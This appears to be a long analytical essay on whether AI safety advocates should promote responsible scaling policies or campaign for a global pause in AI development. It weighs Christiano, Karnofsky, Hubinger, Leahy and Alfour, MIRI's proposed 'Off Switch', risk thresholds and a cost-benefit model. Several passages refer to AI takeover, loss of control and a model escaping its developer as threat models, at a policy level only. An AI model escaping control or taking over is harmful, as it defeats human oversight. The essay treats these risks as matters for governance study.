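The argument later appeared in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains that the earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version focuses on risk from the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen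 but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now lists what it plans to do on its own separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide list unless others do too, though it has made some commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same. This closely resembles the distinction Christiano drw for Patel between an ideal world and the real one. Anthropic also has to publish risk reports explaining its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Critics can examine this reasoning, but the company still makes the initial judgement about its own effect on the world.

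### Stricter and vaguer standards

Karnofsky's standard was stricter than Christiano's 1%. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, a global pause would last until it was clear how to progress a bit further with "negligible" catastrophic risk. Developers would then take that step and pause again before the risk stopped being negligible. He thought that pausing, or alternating between pauses and small steps, might plausibly be right for decades or more.

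Karnofsky didn't define "negligible", but a 1% chance of extinction is hard to call negligible. He was also describing a limit on each step, which has to be very low if there are many steps. His standard and Christiano's "1% or a couple of percent" both apply to imagined worlds in which everyone takes the danger seriously. Neither man claimed that the real world was close to meeting either standard.

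Nuclear power has much more exact limits. According to *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million. If the whole 1% in Christiano's remark were spread over ten years, it would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the regulator's limit for damage to a single reactor core, an accident that may not harm anyone outside the plant.

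The comparison makes 1% look very high, though a nuclear regulator has an easier job. Engineers know how reactors work and how they can fail, so they can estimate the likelihood of rare accidents in a way nobody can for a new AI model. The essay makes the same point but argues that it calls for more caution. It argues that not knowing the risk is itself a failure of risk management, and that developers shouldn't get a looser standard because they understand their product less well.

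In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to attach similar numbers to AI Safety Levels. It discusses limits on risk to society from 0.01% to 0.00000001% a year, and tentatively suggests setting the threshold for ASL-3 a hundred times lower than the one for ASL-4. If a company chose 0.01% a year for ASL-4, a model would reach ASL-3 at 0.0001% a year, or one in a million.

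These limits apply to the risk before the company adds protections, so the remaining risk should be lower. Even without them, a model at the 0.01% threshold would pose a risk of about 0.1% over ten years, a tenth of Christiano's lower figure. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger protections and is not in itself a reason to abandon the model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no such numbers. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* criticizes scaling policies for testing for particular capabilities without first saying how much risk would be too much. One condition it discusses concerns what "the majority of people with any life sciences degree" could do with a model's help. The essay raises the question of whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could make a biological weapon, which can't be answered without a limit on the risk itself. It suggests limits such as "a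 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humans", and says developers should tell the people exposed to a risk how large it is and what they might gain from it.

The essay also reports informal estimates from some forecasters and AI safety researchers of the chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction. Given the testing methods of the time, some estimates were above 1% a year and as high as 5%. They came from people the essay's author happened to ask, so they are weak evidence about the actual risk, but they show the problem with relying on a capability threshold alone. On the highest estimate, one year with an ASL-3 system would carry more risk than Christiano's entire "couple of percent", while on a low estimate the same threshold would be very cautious.

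Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a capability threshold, the point at which a model's abilities would pose too much risk, from a risk threshold, which directly defines how much risk is too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled. Their example of one is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points, with letters in place of both numbers.

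This example measures an increase in risk, so it has the same weakness as the counterfactual argument. If criminals can already get similar help from ten other models, an eleventh might pass because it raises the likelihood very little. A government that wanted to cap the total risk would need to set one limit for all developers, then decide how to divide it. Christiano's "1% or a couple of percent" could serve as that limit, but he did not suggest how much of it any company should get.

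Anthropic's 2026 policy still states its standards for the industry in words. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. People who would accept very different levels of risk could all agree to that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

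## Whether someone who prefers a pause should campaign for one

Christiano thought a global pause would be the safest course, but he spent his time promoting companies' voluntary scaling policies. Some people who shared his fears saw this as a kind of dishonesty. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many people in AI safety of such dishonesty and singled him out.

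### The accusation of silence

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked a line of reasoning they had heard from too many people. These people thought it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) stopped, but that this was infeasible. So they argued for something feasible and kept quiet about wanting a stop, because they thought sounding extreme would damage their credibility. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every sentence is true, because it predictably leaves people believing something false.

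They also thought it was a bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes the belief look rarer, which makes it harder for the next person to voice it. People had often told them that they were in the minority, and that most of the AI safety community thought there was an acceptable way to continue scaling.

Their newest example was scaling policies. They complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that METR had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They wrote that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's, and that his policies were helping to "safety-wash" scaling, or make it look safer than it is. They argued that anyone who thought a saner world would stop all AGI progress could easily prove them wrong by saying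 so publicly.

Christiano had already done something close to that. The essay appeared on 24 October 2023, and he replied in the comments with a link to his own post, which he said he had written the week before because several people had asked him to. A reader commenting on the essay's copy on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, noted that Christiano's post had gone up there the same day, so Leahy and Alfour couldn't have known about it. Christiano also said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, usually with the caveat that this seemed costly and politically difficult.

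Christiano's post answers the accusation of silence. He wrote that the safest action "in an ideal world" would be to pause immediately, which is nearly the sentence Leahy and Alfour had demanded, but with "ideal" in place of "saner". When Richard Ngo asked them in the comments how they felt about "in an ideal world", Ricardo Meneghin replied that calling something ideal presents it as unachievable from the start, so that nobody is to blame for failing. "In a saner world", unlike Christiano's wording, implies that people are behaving badly and could stop.

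Christiano's post is a weaker answer to Leahy and Alfour's complaint that people were much more vocal about scaling policies than about wanting to stop. He mentions the pause only in the last point of his opening summary, and immediately adds that scaling policies can get most of the benefit. A commenter named Akash called the post nuanced but thought it still didn't stress enough that the policies were insufficient. Akash expected that if Christiano told policymakers about a possible tenfold cut in risk, they would take that to mean the plan was good enough.

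He also didn't respond to Amodei's description of a moratorium, although he warned that the word "responsible" could give a false sense of security. He didn't address a more basic objection from a reader commenting on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* either. The reader thought Anthropic had invented its own risk framework, ignored more comprehensive established practices and limited the framework to catastrophes that a model causes directly. In the reader's view, lobbying governments to adopt it would make regulation worse. Christiano, who hoped company policies would help regulators, assumed that the framework was basically sound and needed improving.

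### Whether keeping quiet is lying

In the comments, Leahy and Alfour did not retract the accusation. Joe Collman objected to the phrase "lying for personal gain", saying that people who seek influence because they want a good future for everyone are not seeking personal gain in the usual sense. Alfour conceded only that he could have been clearer. He still counted actions that favour the person taking them, such as making money, as personal gain whatever the final goal. In a follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, one of the two expressed disappointment with readers who said that lies of omission are not lies.

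Leahy and Alfour claimed that many people were hiding the belief that all AGI progress should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, doubted that they believed this. He said many of these people thought policies other than a pause could get the risk below 10%. He himself thought that well-implemented scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could get it below 5%, partly by stopping development where that seemed necessary.

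Greenblatt also thought the essay conflated a pause on training with a pause on everything. He thought a sufficient pause would mean asking companies like Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down, rather than asking AI labs to stop. Working out which kind of pause would be better than good scaling policies was, he said, a difficult technical problem, and he thought this was a major reason people didn't simply say that a pause would be better. Christiano's post supports this explanation, since he endorsed only a pause that met several demanding conditions and was doubtful about one that met fewer.

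Daniel, a commenter on the EA Forum, argued by analogy that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, and that this isn't dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference elsewhere. That seems like the right test, and Christiano's post doesn't misrepresent his preference.

Some people in AI policy may not say everything they believe about AI risk. Eli Tyre, who agreed with almost all of the essay's content but not its framing, described people who left out beliefs because they sounded too extreme or weird. They might argue for regulation by citing the danger of AI-designed biological weapons, which they did believe in, without mentioning their other concerns. Oliver Habryka gave the example of Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, who answered "I don't know" when a US senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI. The commenters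 disagreed about whether Matheny was avoiding the question or answering an unclear one. Ben Pace thought Matheny had avoided it, but called this hiding rather than lying.

It is odd to accuse Christiano of hiding his views, because pause campaigners were already quoting him. Eric Neyman, who worked with him at ARC, reported that the group Control AI had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano giving his odds of an AI takeover. The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Control AI was anonymous at first, but later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Neyman thought the video was an attack on Christiano. Habryka thought it mostly used him as a credible source, but worried that viewers would assume Christiano agreed with the slogan.

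A commenter called 307th also disputed Leahy and Alfour's claim that the AI safety community had made their work harder. 307th argued that pause campaigners owed much of their success to the heads of leading AI companies, who had said publicly that AI might be catastrophic. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field, 307th said, their leaders might have dismissed the idea as science fiction. Another commenter, rotatingpaguro, replied that AI researchers had begun to worry when they saw what the models could do, and would have worried at the same point whoever built them.

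Most of this doesn't undermine the essay's point about the harm of staying silent. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. OliviaJ used to make the same complaint, but after moving to Washington had become more sympathetic to people working with government.

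### The direct case for a halt

Leahy and Alfour imagined public statements from ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy, then from safety staff at the labs, then from the labs' leaders, followed by a common plan. They said little about how a halt would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covered this in much more detail. Barnett and Scher belonged to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had shifted towards policy and communication, and they wrote for the team rather than for MIRI as a whole.

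Barnett and Scher argue that companies are on course to build AI that far surpasses human experts. Nobody knows how to inspect the goals such systems develop in training, let alone shape them reliably, and learning how may take decades. They therefore expect humanity to lose control if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think extinction is the likely result. Competition between companies and countries leaves little time to notice and fix problems. They conclude that the world should stop frontier development and deployment until the field has good reason to believe it can resume safely.

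They compare this with three other futures. In one, the US government races to build superintelligence and gain control over everyone else's AI. In another, private companies keep developing AI under light regulation. In the third, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
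| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they leave out the future Christiano hoped for, in which company policies lead to strict, binding regulation and then to international rules. "Light regulation" is much weaker than that, so the comparison is a better argument against doing little than against his plan.

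Barnett and Scher accept that there isn't enough political will for a halt, so they mainly ask governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if they ever decide to. A government would need to know where the large collections of AI chips are, have the legal power to shut them down, and decide in advance who gives the order. People who disagree about the size of the risk can still support this, because a government might also want an Off Switch to deal with terrorists or a model that has escaped its developer.

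Chips are convenient to control because dangerous training currently needs a lot of them, large numbers are hard to hide, and only a few companies make them. But better algorithms may reduce the number needed, and more countries may learn to make their own. This is an argument for starting early, since a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may no longer be able to enforce a halt.

Barnett and Scher also consider whether the United States should stop first. They expect a halt by the United States alone to be unstable in the long run, because other countries would catch up. But if the United States had a large enough lead, stopping first could allow time for negotiations and show that it took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. If its lead was small, China would have to stop at the same time. This answers part of Christiano's worry about a Western pause, since the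 West would be using the pause to get a wider one. It doesn't help if the negotiations fail, because the United States would then have lost its lead.

Barnett and Scher admit that history offers only partial precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the short-term benefits of these technologies were modest compared with those of AI. AI will probably be very valuable, economically and militarily, well before the point at which they think its development has to stop.

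Despite the argument over lying, their approach resembles Christiano's in that they too prefer one thing and ask for another that seems more achievable. But they put the halt first and explain that the Off Switch is meant to make it possible. A government that builds one therefore knows it is for halting AI development, but it could easily adopt a scaling policy and conclude that scaling is safe if companies follow the rules.

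Public opinion might make a halt more realistic than policy experts assume. In the comments on *We're not ready*, one reader said recent surveys showed considerable support for a strictly enforced global pause, and argued that moral disapproval of AI companies could slow them even without new laws. Another reader doubted that this support would extend to hardware, because a pause lasting more than ten years would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and cause large job losses and a fall in the stock market. The reader didn't expect the public to accept these consequences, which a survey question about "pausing AI" doesn't make clear.

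### Karnofsky's position

Karnofsky published *We're not ready* on 27 October, three days after the dispute began. He was more explicit than Christiano, writing that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now.

The pause he described would be worldwide and backed by regulation. It would stop investment in and work on making AI more generally capable, including by training bigger language models. It would also stop construction of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research into algorithms that could contribute significantly to general capabilities. Developers could still improve AI at particular things, such as resisting attempts to bypass its safety training. He thought development would resume only in steps that carried negligible catastrophic risk.

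He hadn't held this view a few years earlier. By 2023 he thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, so they had less need of bigger ones. He also found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better ways of using existing models, could make a model catastrophically dangerous. If someone stole a model's weights, later improvements might make it dangerous after it had spread.

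Karnofsky was unsure about pauses that fell short of this, but he assessed two examples. He thought a US law stopping training runs above roughly the current scale would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He thought so even if the law did nothing about hardware and there was no sign of international enforcement, because it would signal to the world that the threat was serious. But he thought an executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had very low confidence in the first judgement and called the second a guess.

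Karnofsky's first example resembles the Western training pause whose effects Christiano called ambiguous. Karnofsky shared Christiano's worries about such a pause, but gave more weight to what a popular law would signal to other countries. That is a good reason to campaign, since a campaign is one way to build the broad support he thought would make the law worthwhile.

He nevertheless didn't campaign for a pause himself. He had no settled view on whether he should prioritise any particular policy, though he thought at least someone should be trying to win a pause. He didn't want to be "even a small obstacle" if more people turned out to agree with him, and he wrote the essay partly so that others wouldn't mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition.

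Christiano favoured scaling policies for the time being because people who disagreed with him could accept them, whether they found the risks far-fetched, expected safety research to keep up, or thought the risks were real but small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought it would be extremely valuable for all of them to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, even if they chose the wrong conditions at first.

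The commenter Simeon pointed out that everyone on this list worried less than Karnofsky. People who worried more had strongly criticised scaling policies, so Simeon thought it wrong to call the policies a robust compromise with people who disagreed. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because a compromise with them seemed most likely to produce progress. Another commenter, aysja, questioned whether compromise was appropriate, writing that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky replied that being a compromise counted in a policy's favour but didn't settle the matter.

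He also said he wouldn't oppose a weak policy just because people might think it was enough. He preferred to say that it was an improvement but insufficient, accept it, and then try to persuade people that more was needed. He thought that if everyone fought improvements for fear of false reassurance, it would be harder to build any coalition. This approach works only if someone keeps arguing for more, and Leahy and Alfour said that was not happening.

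Karnofsky had declared his financial interests in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. One reader of *We're not ready* found the first half of the essay very close to their own views and wondered how far these interests explained his support for scaling policies. They can't easily explain his preference for a pause, because a pause would go against them. His practical advice is easier to doubt, because it let Anthropic keep developing AI. His arguments for that advice are public, and people with no such interests made some of the same ones, but a reader has reason to check them carefully.

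### Hubinger's argument against asking for "a pause"

Evan Hubinger had the same kind of conflict. He was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, although he had previously spent three years at MIRI. Hubinger (2023) began *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on 14 October, by praising pause advocacy for building public support for regulation. He complained that pause advocates didn't ask for any definite policy.

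Christiano argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to put that condition into scaling policies. People with no such condition want a permanent stop. He sympathised with them but thought their goal unrealistic, because governments and companies would have to give up something valuable immediately. Under a scaling policy, they would give up only future gains, which he thought they would find easier to promise. He suggested that even a permanent stop was most likely to come through scaling policies with conditions that were essentially impossible to meet.

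Hubinger described how this might lead to safety. Companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities and would admit that they didn't yet know how to show that a model capable of a takeover was safe. Governments would turn the promises into law. By the time such models were close, researchers would have developed tests of whether people understood what was happening inside a model. Governments would then require companies either to pass these tests or to stop scaling and put their resources into understanding their models.

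He said political influence grows with success, as it does for US presidents, who gain power to pass more laws when they pass some. He also argued that if 80% of companies had accepted a standard, a government would have an obvious reason to impose it on the reckless remainder. He wanted campaigners to keep pressing governments, but to ask them for strong scaling policies.

In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Habryka questioned whether Anthropic's policy contained a real pause. He said the security conditions for ASL-3 were a checklist that Anthropic knew how to complete, so he couldn't see how they would ever stop Anthropic when it wanted to continue. Hubinger replied that Anthropic would still have to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the security measures were in place. He accepted that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, and that much depended on how Anthropic later defined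 ASL-4.

That concession weakens his advice. A campaigner can put a condition into a scaling policy only if the company or government agrees to it, and in October 2023 the strictest published policy still lacked the conditions pause advocates cared about most. In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies that governments enforced through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

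In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's essay, Christiano wrote that if a magic button could stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button". He didn't think it was very important to get everyone else to say so too, though. He wanted scientists to be open about the risk, but didn't think a generic pause would make good policy, and compared it to degrowth. He argued that scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that climate change was real, while pressure on them to say that degrowth would solve it had done substantial harm.

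### "Shouted from the rooftops"

The same disagreement arose in the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. A commenter quoted Christiano's sentence about a global pause and wrote that it "really needs to be shouted from the rooftops". Otherwise, the commenter said, the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that it was safe to keep going, when the world was taking huge risks because politicians wouldn't coordinate.

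Hubinger disagreed. Like Christiano, he thought a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem, but he wanted people to shout about the risk instead of campaigning for a pause. He thought many causes had suffered from purity tests that forced scientists to endorse the most extreme policy. He compared demanding support for a pause to making every climate scientist endorse ending capitalism, which he claimed would solve climate change, though saying so wouldn't help.

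A reader replied that saying a policy would work is different from endorsing it, since someone can say in the same statement that a pause would solve the problem and that another policy is more likely to succeed in practice. The reader also objected to comparing a pause to a revolution against capitalism, arguing that it isn't clear that ending capitalism would solve climate change, and that even a successful revolution wouldn't be the best solution, whereas a successful pause would be. The reader added that a revolution disrupts society, while a pause means declining to introduce something disruptive.

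When another comment objected that this was a lot of nuance for the general public, the reader stopped asking for a public campaign and asked only that the statement appear in METR's post, in every scaling policy and in detailed proposals for regulation, provided the writers agreed with it. The reader wanted everyone with real influence over policy to know that people considered a good pause the ideal solution, and that the only arguments against it were about whether it was achievable in the right form. The reader thought a stop was much less likely if influential people didn't know that experts would ideally want one.

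This smaller request is hard to refuse, because Hubinger's comparison is about scientists who have to campaign for something they don't support in practice, and the reader wasn't asking for that. Hubinger might still be right that even a brief mention would reduce support for a proposal, but he offered no evidence beyond the climate example. Another commenter on the EA Forum thought radical demands might instead make moderate ones look more reasonable.

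Another comment distinguished two reasons for not supporting a pause. Someone might think a pause would be better than the policy they are promoting, but withhold support because it is unlikely to happen. Or they might expect it to be carried out badly and do harm. The commenter said that campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and the group PauseAI objected only to the first reason, and weren't asking people who expected a pause to go wrong to support one.

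In his post, Christiano's main doubt about a global pause was that it was unlikely to happen, whereas he thought a Western pause might be harmful. The commenter's view therefore implies that he should have openly supported the global pause but was free to oppose the Western one.

Campaigners don't choose which pause they get. If a movement demands a global halt and governments respond with a short ban on training in a few countries, a campaigner who wanted the global halt but thought it unlikely has helped bring about something they thought harmful. Seth Herd made a similar argument in a comment on Leahy and Alfour's essay, writing that trying to shut everything down and failing could raise the odds of extinction. This is probably the best reason for someone with Christiano's views not to campaign for "a pause" without saying which one.

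But it depends on a forecast of how politicians will respond, and Christiano had said he was no expert on policy. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay about trying to manage which ideas seem respectable, argues that people should hold such forecasts to the same standards as any other prediction about a complex system. Someone who understates a belief for tactical reasons has to predict how others will respond, and how still others will respond to them. Leahy and Alfour were confident that public honesty would gain more time than any scaling policy, which is also a forecast of this kind.

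Stating a preference takes less foresight than running a campaign, and Christiano did state his. METR partly did the same in its edit of 26 October, two days after Leahy and Alfour's essay appeared, by disclosing that its staff disagreed about pausing. That may be as much as a divided team could honestly say.

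## Whether the two positions are consistent

Christiano has called a global pause the safest course, yet he promotes policies under which companies keep scaling. These positions could conflict in three ways. The two statements might contradict each other. They might be logically compatible, but promoting the policies might ruin the chance of a pause. Or it might be wrong to help companies do more safely what the world should not be doing at all. Christiano's critics tended to combine these objections, but each needs a separate answer.

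### No contradiction

Christiano ranks the options by how much each would lower the risk if it happened. His recommendation also depends on how likely each one is and on its downsides, so he can rank a pause first and recommend something else without contradiction.

Lipsey and Lancaster (1973), in *The General Theory of Second Best* (first published in 1956), showed that if one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer the right aim. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who plans to make a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. The cook should make something else or go to a bakery, rather than follow the rest of the recipe. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economics to moral and political principles. A good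 substitute for a global pause therefore need not resemble a smaller pause, and a halt to training in the West that leaves out hardware and other countries may be a poor substitute. The theorem doesn't show that scaling policies are the right one. Judging that requires knowing how feasible each option is. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, treats feasibility as a matter of degree, measured by the chance of an outcome given the best action anyone could take to bring it about. On this view, people should weigh feasibility against how good the outcome would be, and a very good outcome can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, similarly distinguish a yes-or-no test of feasibility from a comparative one.

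### When promoting policies costs too much

A global pause deserves some weight even if it is unlikely. Christiano called it unlikely and costly, but neither makes it impossible. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood points out that Australia could invade Tuvalu, although it is virtually certain not to. Southwood also separates whether something is feasible from whether it would be costly, and warns that mistaken ideas about feasibility can lead people to settle for less than they should. Christiano's position could still fail in practice if promoting voluntary scaling policies hurt the chances of a pause too much.

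We can calculate how far promoting policies could lower the chance of a pause before it did more harm than good. Let *b* be the risk of catastrophe with neither a pause nor good policies, *s* the risk with good policies, and *p* the risk with a pause. Someone who campaigns only for a pause gets one with probability *q*. Someone who promotes policies gets a pause with probability *r*. If no pause comes, the probability that companies adopt good policies and the policies work is *a*.

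After a campaign for a pause alone, the risk is *qp* + (1 − *q*)*b*. After promoting policies, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*)[*as* + (1 − *a*)*b*]. Subtracting the second from the first shows that promoting policies is better when

(1 − *r*) × *a* × (*b* − *s*) > (*q* − *r*) × (*b* − *p*)

The left side is the risk that the policies are expected to remove in cases where no pause happens. The right side is the amount by which promoting the policies reduces the chance of a pause, multiplied by the risk that a pause would have removed.

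Suppose that *b* is 10%, *s* is 1%, *p* is 0.5% and *r* is 2%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, though the first two match the tenfold cut that Christiano hoped for. If good policies have a 30% chance of taking hold and working, the left side is 0.98 × 0.30 × 9, or about 2.6 percentage points of risk. Promoting policies is then the better choice unless it lowers the chance of a pause by more than about 28 percentage points, so a campaign for a pause alone would need roughly a 30% chance of success to do better. If good policies have only a 5% chance, the limit is about 4.6 points, and a campaign with a 7% chance of success would be the better choice.

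In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. Each figure shows how far, in percentage points, promoting voluntary scaling policies can lower the chance of a pause before promoting them does more harm than good.

| Assumption | Good policies have a 30% chance | Good policies have a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 27.9 | 4.6 |
| A pause removes all the risk | 26.5 | 4.4 |
| Good policies only halve the risk | 15.5 | 2.6 |
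| Policies that fail add half a point of risk | 24.2 | −0.3 |
| A pause campaign that fails adds half a point of risk | 31.4 | 9.3 |
| A pause campaign that fails still brings good policies two-thirds as often | 11.5 | 1.6 |

Even if a pause removed all of the risk, the comparison would hardly change. If good policies already remove most of the risk, raising the chance of getting them by one percentage point helps about as much as raising the chance of a pause by one point, so the choice depends mainly on which chance is easier to raise. That explains how Christiano could firmly believe a pause would be safer and still spend his time on something else.

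A higher overall level of danger need not change the limit either. If *b*, *s* and *p* all double, both sides of the condition double and the limit stays the same. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. People at opposite ends of that range should make the same choice if they agree on what fraction of the risk each option removes.

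In practice, pessimists usually disagree about the fraction too. Someone might think the risk is 50%, and that good policies would cut it only to 40% while a pause would cut it to 5%. Their limit is then 6.5 points even if the policies have a 30% chance, so they have good reason to campaign for the pause. Evidence about how far policies can cut risk therefore matters much more to this choice than an overall probability of doom.

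If a pause campaign has only a small chance *q* of succeeding, the possible damage from promoting voluntary policies is also small, because promoting them can't reduce that chance by more than *q*. With a 5% chance of good policies, promoting them is still the better choice if *q* is below about 4.7%, even if the policies eliminate the campaign's chance of success. Someone who shares Christiano's doubt that governments would agree to a global pause can therefore accept much of the critics' argument about crowding out and still promote policies.

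The critics tend to be more hopeful about campaigns. One reader of *We're not ready* argued that the companies building artificial general intelligence involved only a few thousand people and about three important countries, and that almost every successful moral campaign started as an informal public backlash. But another reader thought the technology companies were already too powerful for a backlash to slow them much. Neither gave a probability, and there is little evidence for estimating one.

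### What a failed campaign leaves behind

The formula assumes that a failed pause campaign leaves the world unchanged. That is probably too simple, because a failed campaign could leave the world better or worse off.

Even a failed pause campaign might frighten companies into adopting serious policies as the moderate alternative. If good policies have a 30% chance when someone promotes them and a 20% chance after a failed pause campaign, promoting them adds only ten points. The limit then drops from about 28 points to 11.5. Christiano's case is weaker if companies would have written similar policies anyway, under pressure from people asking for more.

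A failed campaign might also do harm. Karnofsky worried about a temporary ban that ends because companies offer attractive but inadequate protections, or because people decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf". Development might then go much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race might be more intense. Regulation with many loopholes could have a similar effect, since the people most worried about the risk might leave AI development while the less worried carried on. If failure adds even half a point of risk, and good policies have only a 5% chance, the limit doubles to 9.3 points.

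Christiano has doubts about a Western pause, so a campaigner who asks for a global pause and gets a Western one has arguably raised *b*. But a scaling policy can also fail badly, and it would be unfair to count this kind of damage only against campaigning for a pause.

### Whether policies make a pause more or less likely

Christiano believed that company policies would make effective regulation easier, and that a policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely where protections were missing. If this extends to a global pause, then *r* is at least as high as *q*, and the right side of the condition is zero or negative. Promoting policies is then better whenever they have any chance of working, and his two positions support each other. Christiano accepted that if the policies instead made effective regulation harder, that would count against them.

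Karnofsky argued that the danger was small. If there was strong political support for rules stricter than companies wanted, he expected governments to treat the industry's existing commitments as a minimum. If there was no such support, he thought including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit. He therefore thought the policies were worth the risk in either case.

This assumes that companies cannot affect political support, but there is evidence that they can. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked voters, activists and government officials about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, before and after describing voluntary measures by companies. The measures varied in strength (for example, a promise to use 70% or 30% recycled content in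 plastic containers) and in whether half or all of the companies took part. Relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups.

In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation won the political fight in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company joined a weak programme, and 4% when every company joined a strong one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined.

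In the short run, one company's policy is unlikely to persuade the public that the problem is solved. But Christiano wanted other developers to follow Anthropic, and these experiments suggest that crowding out is worst when every company takes part. He also wanted the policies to be strong, but the public might be nearly as satisfied with weak ones.

Suppose a pause campaign has a 10% chance of success, and universal weak policies reduce it by the same proportion as in the simulations, from 68 to 16. The chance then falls to about 2.4%, a loss of 7.6 points. Promoting good policies is still clearly worthwhile if they have a 30% chance, but not if they have a 5% chance.

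That calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the experiments asked about matters like packaging, and people may react differently to a company that says its product could kill everyone. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, which found that company announcements can increase public support for legislation rather than reduce it, depending on people's politics. One possible reason is that a company's action alerts people to a problem that needs regulating. Christiano similarly argued that voluntary scaling policies would make serious precautions seem more legitimate.

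Companies' motives for regulating themselves may depend on whether a regulator is already active. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a government. In the model, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts if no regulator is active, and to head off public regulation if one is. The model also implies that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. That might be a fair trade in many industries, but for frontier AI a delay may be as bad as never passing a law, because a law passed after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

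Christiano's estimate of a tenfold cut in risk assumed that governments would coordinate internationally to regulate AI, not just that companies would keep their promises. If voluntary policies crowd out demand for law, they make a pause less likely, and they also make it less likely that policies ever become good enough to justify his estimate. He thought very good policies would need significantly less political will than a global moratorium, though he allowed that this was debatable, and they would still need a lot. Losing the chance of such policies seems a more serious problem for him than losing an unlikely pause, because the policies are what he was promoting.

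### False security

Inadequate policies could be more dangerous than no policies, even if they had no effect on the chance of a pause. If companies adopted them, officials might drop security rules they would otherwise have passed, or staff who would have objected to a dangerous training run might assume that someone had checked it.

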